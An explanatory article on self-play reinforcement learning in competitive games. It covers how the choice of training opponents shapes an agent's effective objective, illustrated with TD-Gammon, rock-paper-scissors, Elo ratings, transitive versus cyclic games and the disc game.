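# Self-play, opponent pools and the effective objective of agents trained in competitive games

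## Competitive games and learning by playing copies of oneself

Self-play trains a game-playing agent by having it interact with copies or past versions of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). An agent is any program that observes a situation and acts in it. In pure self-play, the only opponent is the agent's current version. Self-play has produced programs that outplay human experts at chess, Go, poker and some video games. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) lists it among the four main techniques that took chess and Go programs past the strongest humans.

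The skills such a program learns depend on which opponents it played during training. Understanding why requires a few ideas from game theory and machine learning.

### Games, policies and rewards

Most of the games in this field, including chess and Go, are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. The players therefore have no reason to cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not zero-sum. In the version that Zhang and colleagues give, two suspects serve seven years each if both confess but two years each if both lie, so they have an interest in common.

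A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its moves from what it observes. In modern programs it is usually a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A policy may involve chance, for instance choosing one move 70% of the time and another 30%.

The reward is the number that an agent is trained to maximise. In board games it normally arrives once, at the end. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go from the AI company DeepMind, which received −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Choosing 0 for a draw means that a policy that wins half its games and loses the other half earns the same average reward as one that draws every game. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, optimised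 the probability of winning instead, which is equivalent to optimising the average reward in a game without draws.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy using rewards. After a game ends, an algorithm changes the weights so that moves that led to wins become more likely and moves that led to losses become less likely. Unlike in supervised learning, where every example comes with the correct answer, the agent is never told what the right move was. A game of sixty moves yields only a single number, so the algorithm has to work out which moves deserve the credit or blame.

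### Why a copy makes a convenient opponent

A learner needs an opponent to generate even one such number. Human experts play too slowly to supply the hundreds of thousands of games a learning program may need. Another program plays faster, but its strength is fixed, so it is usually too strong or too weak for the learner. A beginner that loses every game receives −1 whatever it does, so the reward does not distinguish its better moves from its worse ones. A learner that wins every game has the same problem, because its reward is also constant.

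A copy of the learner avoids both problems. It is available whenever the computer is, and it always matches the learner's strength because the two are identical. The learner therefore wins some games and loses others, and it can learn from the difference between them. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a report on simulated robots that wrestle and kick balls, describes the advantage of self-play as keeping the environment at the right difficulty for the agent to improve.

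In self-play, the training examples also improve as the agent does. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) contrasts this with supervised learning, where a system can be only as good as its training examples. The company's program for a one-against-one version of Dota 2, a fantasy battle game, went from barely matching a high-ranked player to beating top professionals within a month.

An agent playing an exact copy of itself earns an average reward of zero over both seats, however well it plays. Its self-play score therefore cannot show whether it is improving, so measuring progress requires games against other opponents.

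### TD-Gammon

The best-known early success of self-play is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s. In backgammon, two players roll dice to move their checkers around the board and race to remove them all. A player can send an opponent's lone checker back by landing on it, and can build blockades. Winning before the opponent has removed any checkers is called a "gammon" and counts double.

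As Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains, the program's neural network takes a board position and produces four estimates, one for each combination of winner (White or Black) and type of win (normal or gammon). To choose a move, the program scores every legal option and takes the one with the best expected outcome for the side to move. The same network chooses for both sides. After each move the algorithm compares the new estimate with the previous one and changes the weights by this rule, which applies to each of the four outputs:

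w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1, …, t

Here w is the weights and Y(t) is the estimate at step t. The gradient ∇Y(k) is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the estimate at step k. The small constant α sets how far the weights move. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly an error at the current step also corrects earlier estimates, which is how the method assigns credit and blame. The game's actual result enters the calculation only at the last position, where it replaces Y(t+1). At every other position, the rule brings the network's successive predictions closer together.

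Tesauro started the networks from random weights, so both sides played randomly at first, and games often lasted several hundred or even several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal human game. Even so, the networks learned elementary tactics such as hitting enemy checkers and playing safe within a few thousand games. After 200,000 games, the best network that saw only the raw board reached a strong intermediate level. It was roughly as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and also used hand-designed descriptions of the position.

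Tesauro then added those same descriptions to the self-taught network's input, and the resulting program far surpassed every earlier one. The master-level TD-Gammon therefore did not come from self-play alone. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players in 1991, and version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 exhibition games in 1992. Version 2.1 then lost a 40-game session by a single point to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Forty games is a small sample for a dice game, but the program's influence on expert play is further evidence of its strength. For thirty years experts had played certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different play, some top players tried it with success, and slotting nearly disappeared from tournaments.

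Backgammon players may offer to double the stakes during a game. Training did not cover these decisions, which Tesauro handled with a separate formula that used the network's estimates. Robertie found few weaknesses in the program, but they included minor errors in doubling.

### Payoff matrix, best response and Nash equilibrium

Backgammon has more than 10^20 possible positions, too many to write out, but rock-paper-scissors is small enough to fit in a table. This table, called a payoff matrix, gives the result for each pair of strategies. The entries below are the rewards of the player who chooses the row, and the other player's reward is the same number with its sign reversed.

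| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A player who always shows the same hand follows a pure strategy. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each hand, and the player picks a hand at random according to those probabilities. The function u(π, σ) denotes the average reward of strategy π against strategy σ. A best response to σ is a strategy π that maximizes u(π, σ).

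Suppose the opponent shows rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Rock earns 0 on average, because its wins over scissors cancel its losses to paper. Paper earns ½ − ¼ = +¼, and scissors earns −½ + ¼ = −¼. The best response to this opponent is therefore to show paper every time, but a player who does this loses every round to anyone who always shows scissors.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, meaning that neither player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to play each hand a third of the time. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Then rock earns s − p on average, paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r. These add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive, and that hand beats the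 opponent's mixture on average. All three are zero only when r, p and s are equal.

A player using the equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. (How far a policy falls short of this guarantee is its exploitability, discussed in a later section.) In this game, the guarantee requires giving up possible winnings. Against someone who always shows rock, the equilibrium strategy earns 0 on average, while paper would earn +1 every round. "Playing well" can thus mean being safe against everyone or winning as much as possible against a particular opponent, and the two require different strategies.

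The same table works for complicated games if whole policies replace the hand shapes. Each row and column then represents a complete agent, and each entry is the average result when the row's agent plays the column's agent. Zhang and colleagues call this the meta-game.

### Elo ratings

A full table for a hundred agents has thousands of entries, and a single number per agent is much handier. Chess has used one for decades, the rating devised by Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master. The difference D between two players' ratings serves as a prediction of the result. The International Chess Federation, FIDE, works from an official table, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives a formula that closely approximates it:

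P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

P is the expected score of the player whose rating is D points higher, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. In a game without draws, it is the probability of winning. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, so P = 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The table in the FIDE (2023) regulations has the same figure. If a loss, a draw and a win are instead scored as −1, 0 and +1, an expected score of 0.76 corresponds to an average reward of 2 × 0.76 − 1 = 0.52.

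After a game, a player's rating changes by the actual score minus the predicted score, multiplied by a constant. FIDE sets this constant at 20 for most established players rated below 2400, so the weaker player in the example would gain about 15 points from a win.

Only the differences between ratings matter, and they can be added. If A is rated 200 points above B and B 200 above C, the formula predicts that A will score about 0.91 against C, even if the two have never met. This prediction is reliable only if one number is enough to describe each player's strength, which isn't true when strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. When one number is enough, ratings can measure progress that a self-play score cannot. Silver and colleagues tracked AlphaZero's progress in training on an Elo scale, which they computed from games between different players.

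### Winning against whom

A policy's average reward depends on its opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper wins every game against an opponent who always plays rock and loses every game against one who always plays scissors. The choice of training opponents, not the scoring of wins and losses, determines which of these results counts. The next section makes this exact.

The dice in backgammon produce varied positions whether or not the players seek them out. Tesauro argued that in a game without chance, a program that plays only itself might explore a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy whose results look consistent when it plays itself. Researchers had found such failures in checkers and Go, and Tesauro expected that programs for games without chance would need an artificial source of randomness.

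OpenAI's researchers ran into a related problem with their simulated robots. Agents that trained alongside each other learned policies tailored to their particular opponents and failed against new ones with different characteristics. To address this, the researchers trained each agent against several opponents, some from parallel training runs and some from earlier in training.

An opponent may even mislead a learner on purpose. The textbook section *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* describes how an opponent can play badly until the learner has adapted to bad play, then switch to a strategy that exploits this adaptation. The learner can adapt to the new strategy only if its weights are still being updated.

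In each of these cases the learner was rewarded for winning, and it may well have been winning when the trouble began. The rules of a game define what counts as a win, but the training procedure determines which opponents the learner has to beat, whether or not its designers notice.

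## The objective that the choice of opponents creates

Suppose that before each training game, a program picks the learner's opponent at random from an opponent pool, which is the set of agents available to train against. The opponent distribution, written μ, is the list of probabilities the program uses, so μ(σ) is the probability that the learner faces opponent σ. The learner's average result is then

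J(π; μ) = Σ μ(σ) · u(π, σ), summed over all opponents σ in the pool

As before, u(π, σ) is the average reward of policy π against σ. J is the learner's effective objective, the quantity that training actually increases. Many systems add bonuses or penalties to the result of the game, and these are also part of the effective objective.

A learning algorithm doesn't know u, so it estimates J from the games it plays and changes the agent's parameters in the direction that would raise the estimate. Because J is a weighted sum over opponents, that direction is too. Each opponent contributes in proportion to how often the learner meets it, so an opponent outside the pool has no effect.

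From the learner's side, an opponent that never changes works like the dice in backgammon. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, make this precise. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability of reaching situation s′ from situation s when the learner plays a and the opponent plays b. If the opponent's policy σ stays fixed, averaging over its moves gives

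P_new(s′ | s, a) = Σ σ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the opponent's moves b

The opponent no longer appears on the left-hand side, which leaves an ordinary one-player problem with its own rules for what each move leads to. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) points out that each combination of frozen opponents therefore sets a separate problem. Two learners playing chess against different opponents are solving different problems.

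### One reward, two rankings

Take two policies, A and B, and a pool of three opponents, X, Y and Z, in a game without draws. Policy A wins 90% of its games against X, 90% against Y and 30% against Z. Policy B wins 65% against each.

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average, equal thirds | Average, Z half the time | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 90% | 90% | 30% | 70% | 60% | 30% |
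| **Policy B** | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

If the learner meets the three opponents equally often, policy A is better, winning 70% of its games to B's 65%. If q is the share of games against Z, A wins 0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.9 − 0.6q of its games, while B still wins 0.65. B is therefore better when 0.9 − 0.6q < 0.65, which happens when Z is the opponent in more than about 41.7% of games.

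A win earned +1 and a loss −1 throughout, and only the distribution of opponents changed. Calculating with rewards (0.8 − 1.2q against 0.3) instead of win percentages gives the same threshold.

Training changes a policy in many small steps, and the opponent distribution determines which steps count as improvements. Suppose a change to the weights would gain one percentage point against X and Y but lose one and a half against Z. If q is the share of games played against Z, the objective J changes by (1 − q) − 1.5q = 1 − 2.5q points. This is a small gain if each opponent appears in a third of the games, so training moves in that direction, but if Z appears in half the games it is a loss, and training moves the other way.

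The last column of the table shows the worst case instead of an average. *Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy's performance as its result against the opponent that does best against it. By this standard B is far ahead, at 65% to 30%. The worst case is also the lowest value that J can take over all possible opponent distributions, since no mixture of opponents can be harder than the hardest one in it. A program can therefore train for the worst case by always choosing the pool member that currently does best against the learner, updating the choice as the learner changes.

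### Reward, effective objective, ideal and goal

People use "objective" to mean at least four things when discussing game-playing agents. The stated reward is the number the program gives, such as +1 for a win. The effective objective is J, together with any added terms. The ideal is what the designers hoped for, such as a program that nobody can beat. The agent's own goal, if it has one, is whatever its trained network steers towards. In the example, a designer who wanted unbeatable play would choose B, but a training run with equal thirds would favour A, though the stated reward would be the same in both cases.

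Even under the stated reward, an agent can win more than its share of games and still average a negative score. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents on a four-player card game in which the first player to get rid of all their cards wins. Each loser's score is minus the number of cards left in their hand, and the winner's score is the total of those cards. One agent, trained with Q-learning, won 27.3% of its games against three copies of a rule-based program called Smart, slightly more than the 25% that four equal players would each win. Its average score was −0.80 because it lost more points in its losses than it gained in its wins.

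Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2022) describe a general form of this confusion between an objective and the function that a program uses to measure it. If the objective is to reach the end of a maze, the remaining distance may be a poor guide to how good a strategy is, even though it looks like a sensible measure. According to Analytics India Magazine, DeepMind's safety team makes a similar distinction between the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (the blueprint they build from) and the revealed specification (how the system behaves). In a competitive game, the design specification has to include the opponents, because the reward alone doesn't determine J.

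Researchers define the ideal differently. Hernandez and colleagues define it as the policy with the highest expected reward across all possible opponents. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, also aim for performance against all possible opponents, partly because equilibrium strategies do not necessarily score highly. Garnelo and colleagues use the worst case instead. If X, Y and Z were the only possible opponents and were equally likely, A would do better on average and B would do better in the worst case.

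An average over every possible opponent also requires a distribution of opponents, and no distribution is neutral. Garnelo and colleagues observe that there are typically far more ways to play incompetently than to play well. An equally weighted average over all the policies a network could represent would therefore mostly measure how well an agent beats terrible players. Scoring an agent by its worst case requires no distribution, but the score then depends on a single opponent, however unlikely the agent is to meet it.

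Neither ideal can be computed for a game of any substantial size, so designers use a small pool of opponents as a stand-in. Traditionally, the pool was a set of existing programs. Hernandez and colleagues note that this approach works only if those programs beat most other possible policies, which researchers rarely show formally. If the pool is too small, the learner may overfit to those few opponents and remain easy for others to exploit.

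In self-play, the learner's training opponents come from a pool of its own versions. In Hernandez and colleagues' framework, a self-play method consists of a rule for picking opponents from the pool and a rule for deciding which versions enter or leave it. Zhang and colleagues also treat the picking rule as a basic component, and give every policy in a population its own probabilities for sampling opponents. Agents that train side by side under the same rules can therefore have different effective objectives.

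An effective objective describes the pressure that training applies to an agent, but the trained agent may have a different goal. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens certain patterns of computation in a network and that the network need not come to value reward itself.

### Why the self-play score stays at zero

In pure self-play the learner has one opponent, its current copy, so J is its average reward against itself. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write the result of a game as φ(v, w), where v and w are the weights of the two players' networks. The result is positive if v has the better of it. In a symmetric game, swapping the players reverses the sign:

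φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v)

Setting both arguments of φ to v gives φ(v, v) = −φ(v, v), so φ(v, v) = 0. An agent's average result against a copy of itself, taken over both seats, is therefore zero however well it plays.

An agent can learn from self-play even though its average score against an identical copy is always zero, because each update holds the opponent fixed. The agent v starts out identical to the frozen copy w, and the algorithm changes only v to raise φ(v, w). If the new v beats w in 55% of games and loses the rest, its average reward is 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.10. The program then copies the new weights into the opponent, and the average returns to zero.

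The same result follows from calculus. If a small change to the weights raises the score when applied only to the learner, it lowers the score by the same amount when applied only to the opponent. Applying it to both leaves the score unchanged. The algorithm can learn because it uses only the effect of changing the learner.

Scores are just as hard to interpret when two populations train against each other. Simione and Nolfi, who work with simulated predator and prey robots, explain that a flat score may mean that neither side is improving or that both are improving equally fast. A rising score may also mean only that the other side has got worse.

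Simione and Nolfi distinguish three kinds of progress. An agent makes local progress when it improves against its current opponents, historical progress when it improves against earlier ones, and global progress when it improves against opponents in general, including new ones. Local progress can make an agent worse against earlier opponents or opponents in general. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) describes populations that seem to improve at every step but return to strategies they used before.

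To filter out such false progress, Simione and Nolfi kept 80 predators and 80 prey and trained 10 agents from one side against 10 opponents from the other. They then tested the trained agents against all 80 opponents and discarded those that had improved against their training opponents but become worse against the rest. This produced global progress over many generations. Each round of training still optimized performance against only 10 opponents, but selection used the results against all 80, which brought the whole procedure closer to the ideal.

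### Turning opponents into objectives

Balduzzi and colleagues describe the role of opponents using currying, which turns a function of two inputs into a function of one by holding the other fixed. Fixing the opponent w in φ(v, w) gives a function φ_w that takes any agent v and returns its result against w. Each opponent therefore defines an objective in the ordinary sense, a single number for each agent, to be made as large as possible.

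Each column of the rock-paper-scissors payoff matrix gives the objective created by one fixed opponent. Against an opponent who always shows rock, rock scores 0, paper +1 and scissors −1, so the best policy is paper. Against an opponent who always shows paper, the best policy is scissors. A mixture of opponents creates the weighted average of their objectives, which is J. If the mixture contains all three hands in equal parts, every policy averages zero, and the learner has no reason to prefer any of them.

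An agent trained against one fixed opponent has the same objective throughout. In self-play, agent v₁ trains on the objective φ_v₁ and becomes v₂, which trains on φ_v₂ and becomes v₃, and so on. Balduzzi and colleagues describe this as posing and mastering a sequence of objectives, none of which the designers specified in advance. Success at each objective guarantees only that the new agent beats the one just before it. The new agent is also stronger than all the earlier ones if a single rating per agent determines who beats whom, but it may not be in games where strategies beat each other in a circle. Balduzzi and colleagues note that in such games it is unclear which opponents we want agents to get stronger against.

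Garnelo and colleagues showed how much the choice of opponents matters with a small game that has three winning strategies arranged in a circle. They trained two populations of 15 agents on this game, changing only who played whom. In one population every agent played all the others, and in the other each agent played only itself. Plots of each agent's policy during training showed that the two populations explored the strategies in very different ways.

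### Opponents decide which positions the learner sees

Opponents also affect which positions the learner gets to practice, since it practices only those that arise in its games. The probability of reaching a given position is the probability that the learner makes its share of the required moves, times the probability that the opponent makes the others, times the probability of any required dice rolls or card deals. If no opponent in the pool ever makes one of the opponent's required moves, this product is zero, and the learner's policy in that position has no effect on J.

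*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) proves how serious such a gap can be. The learner must find a Nash equilibrium from a fixed set of recorded games. In the example, two players each choose between two actions. Each entry in the payoff matrix is the first player's reward, which the second player tries to keep low.

| | Second player: b₁ | Second player: b₂ |
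|---|---|---|
| **First player: a₁** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **First player: a₂** | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

Suppose the records contain every combination except a₂ with b₁. In game 1, the equilibrium is a₁ against b₁, because the first player's reward would drop from 0.25 to 0 by switching to a₂, and the second player would concede 0.5 instead of 0.25 by switching to b₂. In game 2, the first player would get 1 by switching to a₂ against b₁, and the equilibrium is a₂ against b₂. The two games have different equilibria but identical records, because they differ only in the missing entry. However much data an algorithm has, its answer will be wrong in at least one of the games, where the amounts the two players could gain by each switching alone to a best response add up to 0.25 or more.

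In a one-player problem, it can be enough for the data to cover what the best policy does. Cui and Du show that in a two-player game, the data must cover what happens when either player keeps to the equilibrium and the other does anything at all, including moves a good player would never make. Otherwise, the learner cannot tell whether its policy would do well against those moves.

Unlike Cui and Du's learner, a self-play learner keeps generating new games, and it usually plays with some randomness. But as it improves, its copy stops making many kinds of bad move, so the positions that follow those moves become rare in training. A neural network will still choose a move in such a position by generalizing from other positions, but training will rarely correct the choice if it is wrong.

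Researchers can change the positions an agent trains on without changing its opponent. AlphaZero started every self-play game from the normal opening position. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), Trudeau and Bowling tested a variant called Go-Exploit, which also starts games from positions that came up earlier in training. In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit predicted the winner more accurately than AlphaZero did.

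Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, chose the starting positions more selectively. They explain the effect with a formula for the error that training tries to reduce:

L = Σ ρ(s) · Σ π(a | s) · (q(s, a) − q̂(s, a))², summed over positions s and moves a

Here q is the true value of a move under the current policy, q̂ is the program's estimate, and ρ(s) is the probability of starting from position s. A larger ρ(s) makes errors in that position count for more. Tsai and colleagues favored positions that the program had badly misjudged. They measured the error as the average squared difference between the program's evaluations from that position onward and the game's actual result.

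The method raised an already strong 9×9 Go program's win rate against KataGo, one of the strongest open-source Go programs, from 69.3% to 78.2%, while further training with plain AlphaZero or Go-Exploit brought no improvement. The program still trained only against itself, so the gain came from practising different positions. Training time and network size are limited, so a program may not learn to play rare positions well. With unlimited time and a large enough network, it could master every position that has any chance of arising, and how often each one came up in training would not matter.

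Patwa's card-game results suggest that the same effect can matter more than training and testing against the same opponent. Patwa trained agents against current copies of themselves, against earlier checkpoints (saved versions of the network), or only against Smart. The table gives win rates for the best training algorithm over 1,000 games against each of three test opponents.

| Training opponents | Against Random | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
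|---|---|---|---|
| **Current self** | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| **Earlier checkpoints** | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| **Smart only** | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The effective objective of the agent trained only against Smart matched the last column exactly, yet that agent did worst there. Patwa hypothesizes that Smart, which always plays the same way in the same situation, kept steering games into a narrow set of positions. Another possible reason is that each game against Smart supplied only about a quarter as many training examples as a game of current self-play, because the learner played one seat instead of learning from all four. Each result also comes from a single training run. The effective objective sets the direction of training, but how far a learner improves depends on the experience its opponents give it.

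### Bonuses and penalties

The result of the game is often only part of what a program optimises. A shaped reward pays the agent for intermediate achievements, such as capturing a piece, so that it does not have to wait until the end of a game for its first useful signal. An imitation penalty charges it for departing from some reference policy, often one that copies human play. With both included, the effective objective becomes

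J(π; μ) + c · S(π; μ) − λ · D(π; μ)

where S is the average shaped reward, D is the average distance from the reference policy, and the constants c and λ set how much each matters. Both averages depend on μ, because the opponents influence which positions the agent reaches and thus where it can collect bonuses or incur penalties.

Adding a term to the objective can reverse a ranking, just as changing the opponents can. With equal thirds, policy A from the earlier example has an average reward of 0.4 and policy B has 0.3. Suppose A's distance from human play is 0.5 and B's is 0.2. If λ is 0.5 and there is no shaped reward, A's total is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 and B's is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. B ranks higher whenever λ is greater than one third, although it wins fewer games.

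Shaped rewards can also move self-play scores away from zero. If both players in a chess game earn a bonus for every capture, two copies of an agent can both raise their scores by exchanging more pieces, even if they play no better. Subtracting each player's bonus from the other's reward makes the game zero-sum again.

Discounting is a less obvious change to the objective. Many algorithms multiply a reward by a number slightly below 1 for every step before it arrives. At 0.99 per step, a win twenty steps away counts for about 0.82 of an immediate one, so the agent has a reason to prefer quick wins and slow defeats.

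Patwa also tested a bonus for unpredictability that was proportional to the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over its moves. Without the bonus, the agent often put more than 90% of its probability on one move, even in unclear situations. A weight of 0.05 raised the win rate against Smart from 37.1% to 43.5%, but a weight of 0.10 raised it only to 39.7%. Patwa suggests that too large a bonus makes the agent choose worse moves for the sake of variety.

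## Games with a strength order and games with cycles

In the last section's example, policy A did better than policy B against opponents X and Y but worse against Z, so the choice of opponents determined which policy training would favour. In some games this cannot happen, because an agent that does better than another against one opponent does better against all of them. The choice of opponents then affects only how fast an agent learns, whereas in a game with cycles it also affects what the agent learns to do.

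### When a rating fixes the result

Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if every agent v has a rating f(v) and the result of any match is the difference between the two ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

A learner training against a fixed opponent w can change f(v) but not f(w), so all it can do is raise its own rating. A mixture of opponents leaves it with the same task, because its effective objective is then

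J(v; μ) = f(v) − Σ μ(w) · f(w), summed over all opponents w in the pool

The sum is the pool's average rating. A stronger pool lowers every policy's score by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Win probabilities cannot follow this formula exactly, since they stop at 0 and 1 while rating differences can keep growing. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore also define monotonic games, in which an increasing function σ converts the rating difference into a result:

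φ(v, w) = σ(f(v) − f(w))

The Elo formula has this form, with an S-shaped σ. Since σ is increasing, a higher rating still means a better result against every opponent, so the best policy is still the same for every pool.

The opponent does affect how easily a learner can find that policy. As the first section explained, a learner gains little from playing a badly matched opponent. Under the Elo formula, gaining 10 rating points raises the chance of beating an equal opponent by about 1.4 percentage points, but adds less than 0.06 percentage points against an opponent rated 800 points lower. That improvement would be hard to detect even over 10,000 games, because the measured win rate would have a random error of about 0.1 percentage points. Balduzzi and colleagues consider self-play well suited to monotonic games because it keeps the rating difference close to zero, where a change in rating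 has the largest effect on the chance of winning.

Many authors use "transitive" more loosely, for any game in which K beats M whenever K beats L and L beats M. The choice of opponent can still matter in such games. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games that illustrates this. In one of them, K beats both L and M in 55% of games, while L beats M in 95%. There is no cycle, and K is the strongest player, but a learner that trained only against M would do better to play like L. Elo ratings are also misleading here, because if all pairs meet equally often, L wins the most games in total and gets the highest rating, although it loses to K more often than not.

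### Splitting a game into two parts

At the other extreme are cyclic games, in which every agent's results average out to zero:

Σ μ(w) · φ(v, w) = 0 for every agent v

Here μ(w) is agent w's share of the whole population. With infinitely many agents, the sum becomes an integral. An agent that beats some agents always loses to others, as in rock-paper-scissors when the three hands have equal shares.

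Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. Let f(v) = J(v; μ), v's average result against the population. The differences f(v) − f(w) form the transitive game. Subtracting them from the actual results φ(v, w) leaves φ(v, w) − f(v) + f(w). When this is averaged over all opponents w, the first two terms cancel and the third becomes the population's average rating, which is zero because one player gains what the other loses in every pairing. The remainder therefore averages zero for every v, which makes it a cyclic game.

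Suppose R beats S by 0.6 on average, S beats T by 0.6, and R and T are even. With equal shares, their ratings are 0.2, 0 and −0.2.

| Pairing | Result | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R against S** | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| **S against T** | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| **R against T** | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

The last column is rock-paper-scissors with smaller stakes: R beats S, S beats T and T beats R, each by 0.4.

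In a game with a cyclic part, both the split and the order of strength depend on the population. If R makes up 60% of it and S and T 20% each, the ratings become 0.12 for R, −0.24 for S and −0.12 for T. T now ranks above S, even though S beats T, because T does better against R, the most common agent.

### How Elo ratings conceal cycles

Elo gives each player a single number, so it cannot represent the cyclic part of a game. If rock, paper and scissors play each other equally often, they get equal ratings, and the formula predicts a 50% chance of winning in matches whose result is certain. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that near-copies of an agent can distort the ratings. Adding a second scissors player, for instance, moves rock to the top, because rock now has two opponents it can beat.

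Final ratings can also depend on the schedule of matches. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that at least two schedules lead to different final ratings unless the log-odds of winning (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) are exactly differences between ratings. Their proof uses schedules in which only one chain of matches connects any two players. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 75% of games. A 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 191 Elo points. If the only matches are A against B and B against C, A ends up 382 points above C, and the formula gives A a 90% chance of beating C, although the real chance is 25%. If the only matches are B against C and C against A, B comes first and A comes last.

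Hamilton and colleagues also prove that if a fixed schedule connects all the players, directly or through others, there is exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero. Elo ratings can therefore look stable in a game full of cycles. When researchers use ratings to track training and each checkpoint plays only the one before it, the schedule is a single chain, and the ratings rise as long as each new checkpoint beats its predecessor.

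### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues use a simple game to show how an agent can keep winning without getting anywhere. Each agent is a point v = (v₁, v₂) in a disc centred on (0, 0), and the result of a match is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

The payoff to v against w is the product of the two agents' distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. So v beats every agent less than half a turn ahead of it anticlockwise and loses to every agent less than half a turn behind. Three agents spaced a third of a turn apart therefore form a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

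Suppose self-play starts at (1, 0), in a disc large enough that the agent never reaches the edge. As usual, the program freezes a copy w and changes only v. Raising v₁ slightly changes the result by w₂ times the increase, and raising v₂ changes it by −w₁ times the increase. The gradient is therefore (w₂, −w₁). Since the copy starts out identical to the learner, a step of size 0.1 gives

new v = (v₁ + 0.1 · v₂, v₂ − 0.1 · v₁)

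The first update moves the agent to (1, −0.1), which beats (1, 0) by 0.1. After each later update, the agent also beats its previous version, by 0.1 times the square of that version's distance from the centre. Each update rotates the agent about 5.7 degrees clockwise around the centre and moves it 0.5% further out.

| Updates | Position | Turn completed | Result against predecessor | Result against the starting agent |
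|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | (1.00, −0.10) | 6° | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| **16** | (−0.03, −1.08) | 91° | +0.12 | +1.08 |
| **32** | (−1.17, 0.06) | 183° | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| **47** | (−0.04, 1.26) | 268° | +0.16 | −1.26 |
| **63** | (1.37, 0.01) | 360° | +0.19 | −0.01 |

For the first quarter of a turn, the agent seems to be improving well, since it beats both its predecessor and its original self by growing margins. After three-quarters of a turn, it loses heavily to its original self, even though it has won every match against its latest predecessor. After 63 updates, it faces the same way as at the start, about 1.37 from the centre.

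The extra distance comes from taking steps of finite size, and with smaller steps the path gets closer to a perfect circle. An agent further out wins by more but also loses by more, so the extra distance is not an improvement. The only agent that nobody can beat is at (0, 0), and the learner is moving away from it.

The learner is not following the gradient of any fixed quantity g(v). If its update direction, (v₂, −v₁), were the gradient of g, the slope of g in the v₁ direction would be v₂, which changes at a rate of +1 as v₂ increases. The slope in the v₂ direction would be −v₁, which changes at a rate of −1 as v₁ increases. These two rates would have to be equal for any smooth g, and they are not. The circular path also rules out such a g. Following the gradient of g always raises g, so an agent that went all the way round would return to the same point with a higher value of g, which is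 impossible because g has only one value at each point.

A fixed opponent, by contrast, gives the learner a fixed objective. The gradient always points straight down against (1, 0) and to the right against (0, 1). Each opponent leads to a different best policy, unlike in a transitive game, where all opponents lead to the same one.

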